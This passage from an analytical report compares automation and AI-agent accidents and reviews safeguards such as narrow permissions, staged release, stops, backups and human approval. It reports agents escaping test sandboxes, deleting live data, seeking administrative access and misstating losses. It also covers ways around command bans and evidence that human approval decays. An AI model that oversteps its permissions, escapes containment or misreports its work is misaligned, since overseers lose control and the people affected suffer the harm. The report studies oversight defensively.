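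| Anthropic, 2026 | Documented | Documented | Absent | Documented | Absent | Absent | Nobody halted the runs; found up to 7 months later |

Several marks in the table are judgement calls. Replit is marked for an uncontrolled change because the agent altered live data during a code freeze. Its mark for a failed stop is disputed because the agent ignored repeated warnings, but the user could have cut off its access. Faulty software releases are on record at Chase and on Amazon's shopping site, but nobody has published which checks were missing. The table omits the test incidents at Google and Meta, about which less is known, and the accidents aboard Aegis ships, which published accounts do not blame on automatic firing.

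### Which failures recur

Seven of the eleven cases have documented excess authority, six have documented lapses in supervision, and five have both. These two factors account for 13 of the 20 documented marks. The combination is plausible because broad permissions increase the damage a mistake can do, and a person who cannot follow the system is unlikely to catch the mistake.

Excess authority is also documented in the most settings, all except air defence. Air defence crews did need automatic firing against ballistic missiles, but they used it in airspace shared with friendly aircraft. Hindsight inflates this count somewhat, since any permission that led to harm looks excessive afterwards. The classification is best supported where somebody had granted the access for another purpose, as with the PocketOS token for managing web domains.

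Uncontrolled change is the hardest type to count, with three documented cases and four disputed ones. If all the disputed cases of both types were confirmed, uncontrolled change would be as common as lapsed supervision. Companies seldom publish their release records, so outsiders often learn that a change broke something but not how the change was tested.

Failed attempts to stop the system are documented only at Knight and Anthropic. In many of the accidents, people had little opportunity to intervene. The PocketOS deletion finished before anyone could react, and the laboratories' agents worked for hours without anyone watching closely enough. Knight is the clearest case in which people could see that something was wrong and still could not stop it. The 13 hours often quoted for Kiro, including in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), is the reported length of the outage and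 does not show how long the agent took to do the damage.

Failed recovery and the loss of an informal check are documented only in the Pittsburgh case. Missing fallbacks did less lasting harm in the software cases because the deleted data was recovered. The loss of an informal check may be specific to hospitals, where so much work depends on conversations at the bedside. But it may also have been noticed there only because researchers have watched doctors and nurses at work, while nobody seems to have studied a trading desk or a software team in the same way before an accident. The only possible parallel in the other cases is the outdated wiki advice at Amazon.

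### Older automation and AI agents

In six of the cases, an AI agent or AI tool took the harmful action itself: the Ontario hospital, Replit, PocketOS, Kiro, OpenAI and Anthropic. Excess authority is documented in all six, but in only one of the three cases involving older systems, Knight. There are few cases, but they suggest why agents might be more prone to excess authority.

Knight's router and Patriot's firing logic followed fixed rules. If Knight had retested its old code after the 2005 change, it could have seen the code send orders endlessly, as it did in 2012. An agent, however, chooses its own steps, so testing the steps people expect may miss the ones it takes. Railway had designed its API for deployment scripts, which send only the commands somebody wrote into them. Abdelwahab explains that an agent instead works from its interpretation of a task, which can drift.

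Abdelwahab thinks that a person who makes a mistake stops to ask for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. But Knight's engineers carried on and made things worse by hand. Abdelwahab also works for the company whose API deleted the data, so he had some reason to emphasize the agent's conduct.

The people running the systems also differ in training and experience. The Army chose what its Patriot crews learned, and the hospital could train its doctors before the switch. Railway once served mostly engineers, but many customers now arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience. Lemkin told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the Replit agent's statement about the lost data. A trained operator might have known to do so from the start. Professional skill doesn't guarantee safety, though, since Patriot crews had learned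 to trust their system too much and Amazon's engineers were experts.

The clearest difference is how the systems got their access. Knight had built its router to send orders to the market, and the Army had bought Patriot to fire missiles. Kiro, the PocketOS agent and the Ontario note-taker used access granted to a person or for another job. When an agent uses existing access, the organization may never decide separately what the agent should be able to do, so it has no obvious occasion to review that access. This applies to only half of the agent cases. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws to get online, and Anthropic's had a connection that nobody knew was open.

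### Rival explanations

The table favours the theory of missing routines because its columns come from that theory. A fairer test is how well other explanations fit the same accidents.

Of the cases, Patriot best supports the explanation that the technology was immature, because better training would not have repaired its equipment for identifying aircraft electronically. After the shootdowns, an Army briefing described electronic identification as having "low reliability", according to GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

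Pittsburgh fits worst, because Seattle used the same product without a similar rise in deaths. Electronic ordering also had a good record elsewhere, including among children. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, a paper on comparing complex interventions, draws on a review of 20 trials of electronic prescribing for children, 15 of which measured medication errors. Nine found significantly fewer errors. Four found reductions and two found small increases, but these six results could be due to chance.

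The bank outages of November 2026 are the best support for time pressure or wartime stress as a factor. Stanciuc quotes a congressional official who said that flaws found by AI increased "the urgency to patch right away". On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed real-time AI security patching for the recent banking problems (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). His statement makes the evidence slightly stronger, but he does not run Chase, and he has the same interest in this explanation as other bank executives.

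The OpenAI case fits least well, because almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the decision to stop the tests. Commercial pressure may have played a part, but the published accounts do not describe an emergency.

Patriot crews made similar mistakes in war and in later tests, so wartime stress was not necessary for them. The job itself produces some of the pressure. Hawley recalls a general asking how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

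Knight is the strongest case for blaming operator error, because the accident began when one technician missed one server. Even there, a second person checking the work could have caught the mistake. Operator error fits Pittsburgh least, because doctors, nurses and pharmacists could all follow the new procedure correctly and still deliver a drug too late.

Organizations sometimes prefer to blame individual error. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot officer, while Hawley argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Amazon called the Kiro outage "user error", but it traced the error to a misconfigured role, a setting that an organization can check in advance. An Amazon employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

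PocketOS is the strongest example of an accident involving a weak vendor product, and Railway changed its API afterwards. Knight fits this pattern least because it wrote its own router. Amazon is hard to classify because it both made and used Kiro.

OpenAI's agents provide the best evidence of misaligned behaviour by the model, because many recognized that the attack was outside their task and went ahead. Among the cases with AI, the Ontario note-taker is the weakest example. It recorded a meeting and sent out a summary, as designed, and the harm came from its being in the meeting at all.

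PocketOS falls between these two. Crane stresses that he was using what he considered the best model on the market, with explicit safety rules, and it still deleted his data. But another Railway customer had made a similar mistake by hand. Labels can hide this mix of causes. An automatic classification in the AI Incident Database entry on Kiro lists AI as the main cause, while Amazon blames access settings.

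Some of these explanations are compatible with the theory of missing routines. A company may skip a test because of time pressure, operator error can go uncaught when there is no second reader, and a weak product may leave a small customer unable to limit its agent. Immature technology and misaligned behaviour are stronger alternatives to the theory, because either could cause accidents even in a well-prepared organization. OpenAI's case partly supports them, since the company had tested its sandbox and still missed the flaws that let its agents out.

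If nobody yet knows which routines work, an organization can be unprepared even while taking every precaution its competitors take. Amazon admitted in an internal note that safeguards were incomplete, which suggests that this kind of immaturity may also matter.

### What a collection of accidents can show

These accidents are well known because something went wrong. They can therefore show how missing routines lead to harm, but not how often. The chance of an accident for an organization that lacks a routine is:

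share of accidents in which the routine was missing × overall chance of an accident ÷ share of all organizations that lack the routine

The cases provide some information about the first term and almost none about the other two.

Knight's history shows that looking only at missing routines can mislead. Its old code had no working stopping rule for seven years before anyone triggered the code. In 2011 the same routines were missing, but there had been no disaster. Patriot crews likewise used automatic mode throughout the 1991 Gulf War without shooting down a friendly aircraft, although they were more experienced than the crews in 2003, so the comparison is not clean.

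Whether a deployment counts as a failure depends on which outcome an observer chooses. The Defense Science Board investigated two fatal Patriot accidents and one close call, yet it called the system's performance against missiles in 2003 a "substantial success", according to SpaceNews. The same deployment could therefore be included in a study of successful missile defence.

A single accident can still be strong evidence about mechanisms. At Knight, the seven updated servers worked until staff removed their new code, and then malfunctioned like the eighth. This was close to a controlled experiment, and it leaves little doubt about what the missed server did, but we can't tell from it how many other brokers had old code on their servers.

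The comparison of hospitals does the most to solve the selection problem, because it includes hospitals where deaths did not rise and patients from before and after each switch. Seattle's experience makes it unlikely that the product alone caused Pittsburgh's deaths. We can't tell from the comparison which preparation mattered, since the hospitals differed in several at once and treated different patients. The 20 trials in children give a rough idea of how often electronic prescribing goes badly. Three suggested that it could increase harm, and one found a significant rise in deaths. The true share would be higher if other hospitals had bad results and didn't publish them.

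The comparison between Patriot and Aegis is weaker because there is no error rate for Aegis, and Aegis had its own disaster with the *Vincennes*. The two cases help show how crews make fatal mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how many of Patriot's accidents the Navy's methods would have prevented.

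## Which preparations reduce accidents, and how strong the evidence is

Organizations can prepare for each of the six failure types in a way that should reduce the number of accidents or the harm they do. Nobody appears to have tested any of these preparations in a randomized trial across organizations. The best available evidence comes from comparisons between organizations, followed by before-and-after studies of one organization, then single incidents, then expert judgement.

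| Preparation | Failure type | Best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on hard cases, with a qualification test | Lapsed supervision | Patriot crews repeated old mistakes in 2006, after the software improved but the training did not | Before and after, with no control group |
| A separate identity and narrow permissions for each agent | Excess authority | The deletions by Kiro and at PocketOS | Single incidents |
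| Staged release with a quick way back | Uncontrolled change | Surveys of software professionals | Comparison, based on their own answers |
| A rehearsed stop with a measured halting time | Failed stop | Knight Capital's 45 minutes | Single incident |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | Failed recovery | PocketOS's three-month-old copy | Single incident |
| Study of how people really do the work, before installation | Lost informal check | Pittsburgh and Seattle | Comparison of two hospitals that also differed in other ways |

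Weak evidence matters less for some preparations than for others. A server that blocks database deletion will do so however the agent interprets its instructions, so one well-documented incident can be convincing evidence for this safeguard. But nobody can tell whether a training course changes people's behaviour without measuring it.

### Training on hard cases

People who supervise an agent need practice with agent errors that look correct. A trainer can collect these errors from logs and tests, mix them with correct work so that trainees don't learn to reject everything, and explain the right answer after each decision. Trainees should qualify by catching a set share of the errors rather than by finishing the course.

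People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are ready to check an agent's work. In an experiment for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, did not look for evidence that would have exposed the fault, or misread that evidence when they had it. Training could therefore focus on choosing a check that would fail if the work were wrong. The researchers didn't train anyone, so the experiment can't show how much this would help.

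Better displays may help too. In the user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they searched the usual long list of an agent's steps.

The Patriot test is better evidence that poor training leaves mistakes in place than that good training removes them. Organizations can also lose the benefits of training when people change jobs, as in the Army, or gradually stop following a warning, as on the *Gettysburg*.

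### Separate identities and narrow permissions

An agent with its own account can have fewer permissions than any employee. The server refuses any action the agent isn't permitted to take, and the log shows whether a person or the agent made each request. Somebody reviews the permissions before the agent gets access and later removes any it no longer needs.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic check stopped it. An account that could not grant administrative roles would have stopped it even if the check had missed the request.

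Narrow permissions often fail because they interrupt work and people widen them. A sandbox is safe but needs new settings for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

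An agent can also do unwanted things within its limits. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to. Agents are designed to look for another way to do a task when a person denies a request, so they may find a way around a ban on one command. A limit therefore has to cover the outcome, for example by blocking deletions in the database itself.

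### Staged release and software stability

In a staged release, a team sends a change to a few machines or customers, compares them with the rest, and then extends the change or withdraws it. The team also practises withdrawing changes, so it knows the old version still works.

The largest body of evidence on software releases comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who work in software. In its 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput (how fast teams deliver changes) and 7.2% higher instability (how often releases fail or need unplanned repairs). In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability.

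These results mostly concern AI assistants, because 61% of respondents in 2025 never used AI as an agent. DORA measured adoption by combining how much people relied on AI, how readily they turned to it and how much they trusted its output. The link with instability might come partly from trusting AI too much, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the effect of that trust from the effect of using AI.

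Google Cloud (2025) interprets the pattern to mean that more changes lead to instability when teams lack strong automated testing, good version control and fast feedback. Nearly 40% of DORA's respondents belonged to groups that combined high throughput with low instability. This supports the interpretation by showing that teams can have both, but it doesn't show that testing is the reason.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) disputes the idea that strong engineering protects a company. It reports that the volume of work has risen and quality has fallen at every later stage of development. Faros sells software to engineering managers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But DORA had also suggested that established technical practices might "no longer suffice" and might have to change. If so, a company with good release checks cannot assume they will still work when it makes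 several times as many changes.

Some companies have acted on that concern. Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response to a rise in monthly code changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

An example in DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) can be extended to show the value of fast recovery. The example assumes that AI raises a company's releases from 50 to 56 a year and the share that fail from 5% to 6%, that each failure lasts four hours, and that an hour of downtime costs $100,000. These figures are calculator inputs, not findings. The last column adds a faster recovery.

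| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and faster recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per year | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| Share that fail | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Failures per year | 2.5 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| Hours to recover | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cost of downtime per year | $1.00 million | $1.34 million | $1.01 million |

Recovering an hour sooner cancels almost all of the extra cost, even if just as many failures occur. Many teams could cut their recovery time by much more than an hour, since about 43% of respondents in 2025 said they generally took a day or longer to recover from a failed release.

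Knight Capital's failure showed that a trial stage needs to handle real work, and that the team needs to check that the old version still works under current conditions.

### Stops and backups

A team can rehearse a stop by triggering a harmless fault in a test copy of the system and measuring the time until the last unwanted action. It helps to time three steps separately: noticing the fault, finding someone who is allowed to order a halt, and disconnecting the system. Better monitoring shortens the first step, clear authority shortens the second, and better software shortens the third. OpenAI's 35-second limit covers only disconnecting the system.

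Knight's losses show how expensive a slow halt can be, but nobody has published a comparison of organizations that rehearse stops with those that don't. A deletion that takes nine seconds is over before anyone can stop it, and the stop command may not work, as in the Anthropic test where the model could not end the exercise. Halting an agent halfway through a task can also leave records worse off than letting it finish, so a drill should include checking for half-finished changes and doing the work without the agent for a while.

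Backups help even when nobody notices the problem in time, as PocketOS's old copy showed. They should be stored where the agent can't access them, and staff should regularly practise restoring them.

A backup can copy a file that is already corrupted, as happened to one Claude Code user, so an organization needs several copies from different dates. Backups also can't recall leaked files or reverse a completed trade. Drills carry some risk too, as Knight's 2011 recovery test showed.

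### Studying the work before automating it

Written procedures leave out many of the ways people catch errors. Observers can find these informal checks by following staff through ordinary and urgent shifts and asking who noticed each problem and how. The organization can then keep each check, replace it or decide that the check is no longer needed. Koppel and colleagues used this method to study a hospital ordering system, but only after doctors had started using the system.

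The best evidence for doing it beforehand is Seattle's consultation with Pittsburgh's staff, but Seattle also made other preparations, so nobody can say how much the consultation contributed.

Hospitals can also test an ordering system with made-up patients. In the research Longhurst cited, staff at more than 60 hospitals did this, entering dangerous orders to see whether the software would warn them. Such a test can find missing warnings, but it does not measure how long a nurse waits for a drug. A timed rehearsal of an urgent admission, from the first phone call to the first dose, would have been more likely to reveal Pittsburgh's problem.

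An organization may also fail to act on what its staff already know. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones from 2014. The drones took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle, and some units left them behind when they deployed. But officers had few ways to report these problems and good reasons to report success. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, served in a squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army kept the programme until 2025.

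### Why approval steps decay

Many organizations rely on the simpler precaution of having a person approve each action before the agent takes it. This works badly when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless, although it looks safer than any of the six preparations because the approver can refuse any action.

As an invented example, suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading one properly takes 30 seconds. Reading them all properly takes 100 minutes a day. About 82% of days have no dangerous requests, and finding one takes more than eight hours of reading on average. A developer who stops reading saves 100 minutes a day and will usually see no bad result for days, and each harmless request makes the next one seem safer.

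Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands from a coding agent. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in Claude Code. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one routine request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

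The fall from 17% to 5% supports the idea of decay, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already approved 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than developers are at work. Even at the start, they missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands, so decay explains only part of the failure.

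Anthropic ran the same commands through an automatic check that uses a model to block risky actions, and the check blocked 89% of them. The published totals are enough to calculate how much a person would have added.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using the check and people together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. People caught 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only 5% (six commands) of those it missed. Six is too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern fits the old objection that a second check adds little if it tends to miss the same things as the first.

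Anthropic tested its own product and published the results when it made the automatic check the default for many customers. The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that people who must constantly approve actions will stop paying attention, but he notes that the check still missed 11% and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, which is reasonable only if those requests are rare enough for people to read them.

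In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for real open-source projects. They divided each person's reviews into ten chronological stages. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over a similar period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

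The change in reviewers' behaviour could be a reasonable response to better code, because suppliers updated the agents during the study and the researchers did not measure the code's quality directly. The researchers consider the fall in comments a sign of declining effort, but reviewers who find fewer faults also have less to write. The study therefore shows that reviewers' behaviour changed with experience, but not that more faults got through.

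Approval can also fail because the request leaves out information the person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script may look routine even when the script contains commands the user cannot see.

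*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on the subject consists of artificial tasks or general argument. Nobody has shown how often real accidents result from people approving requests without reading them. But the experiment, the code reviews and practitioners' accounts of clicking through familiar requests suggest that requiring a person to approve every action is a weak safeguard.

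An organization can require human approval only for the few decisions that matter, and show reviewers what will change and whether they can undo it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. They may reject many plans because they want something different, not because they see a danger, but they evidently read the plans. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, but tested neither idea. A company could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally insert harmless imitations of dangerous requests to measure how many its staff catch.

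### Whether an organization can learn without using the system

The strongest objection to preparing first is that organizations learn routines mostly by using a system. The hard cases for a training course come from errors the agent has made, and setting sensible permissions requires knowing what the agent needs to do. According to adoption-capacity theory, an organization cannot buy this kind of knowledge. A company that waits until it has every routine may therefore never start.

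DORA makes a version of this argument. It expects most organizations to go through the early dip of a J-curve, which it calls the "tuition cost" of adopting AI, and warns that leaders often cancel good projects because they mistake the dip for failure. The argument is sound when the company bears the consequences itself, but weaker when patients or customers bear them, because they did not agree to do so.

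Delaying deployment can also kill people. Steckler notes that American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles, and that delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. Ukraine has cut its approval process for drones and other unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One Ukrainian soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This approach works because the drones are cheap and plentiful, and a person still controls most of them.

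The Pentagon has chosen to deploy a much wider range of systems quickly. Its AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt the most capable models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that a presidential memorandum in June also required deployment within a month. The memorandum called for assurance that the systems are reliable and controllable, but it did not make any office responsible for this or fund it.

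Meanwhile, the Pentagon's capacity for testing shrank. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of its main office for operational testing. Kane and Chaudhry put the cut at roughly half and Steckler puts it at nearly 74%, though they may be counting different groups of staff. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. It had also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

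Both articles favour faster adoption. Kane and Chaudhry say the removal of many old barriers is overdue, and Steckler wants the armed forces to experiment more and abandon failures sooner. But Steckler still wants testing and oversight "modernized, not eliminated", with field trials for cheap, simple systems and closer scrutiny for complex ones. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security approval for models that change often, but keep a separate, independent test of whether a model does what its supplier claims. Their example is Maven, which helps select targets. In a 2024 evaluation, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has closed.

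Kane and Chaudhry also argue that testing speeds up adoption, because commanders use only what they trust. Consistent with this, Steckler reports that in 2024 the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. But Ukraine shortened its tests and adopted drones faster. Testing probably helps adoption most where a failure would be expensive or deadly.

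An organization can learn from a limited trial. For example, a shop might let an agent issue refunds of up to $20 in one region. The shop could hold each payment for a day and have staff read every decision at first. Staff would discover the agent's typical errors and could practise stopping it, and the worst mistakes would cost little.

This reply fails if the limits do not actually restrict the agent. The AI laboratories thought they were running contained tests in 2026, but their agents reached other organizations' systems. A trial that uses an employee's password or a shared database has the same weakness.

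A trial may also be too small to reveal a rare error. If an agent completes *n* independent actions without a serious mistake, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that serious mistakes happen less than once in 10,000 actions, the shop would need about 30,000 actions without one. An agent taking 2,000 actions an hour would finish these in 15 hours, but a person checking each one for 30 seconds would need 250 hours.

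A trial is also less useful when its conditions differ from those of actual use. Steckler attributes the poor performance of the American Switchblade drone in Ukraine partly to early tests that did not prepare it for heavy electronic jamming. Similarly, a trial with experienced volunteers on quiet days is weak evidence of how a tired night shift will manage. If a supplier replaces the model every few months, the new model may make different errors from those staff learned to recognize.

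In an emergency there may be no time for a trial, and using an untested system can still be the better choice, but it can also lead to heavy losses. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. Steckler concludes that what the military has built, tested and trained with before a war will matter far more than what it improvises during one, which is a reason to start trials early.

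The objection applies to some of the six preparations more than others. An organization can observe its existing work, narrow an agent's permissions, restore a backup and practice stopping the agent before the agent does any real work. It has to learn mostly from use which hard cases to cover in training and how quickly to extend a release. The need to learn by doing is therefore a good reason to begin a limited trial, but only with enforced limits, a working way to stop the agent and a way to undo the damage.
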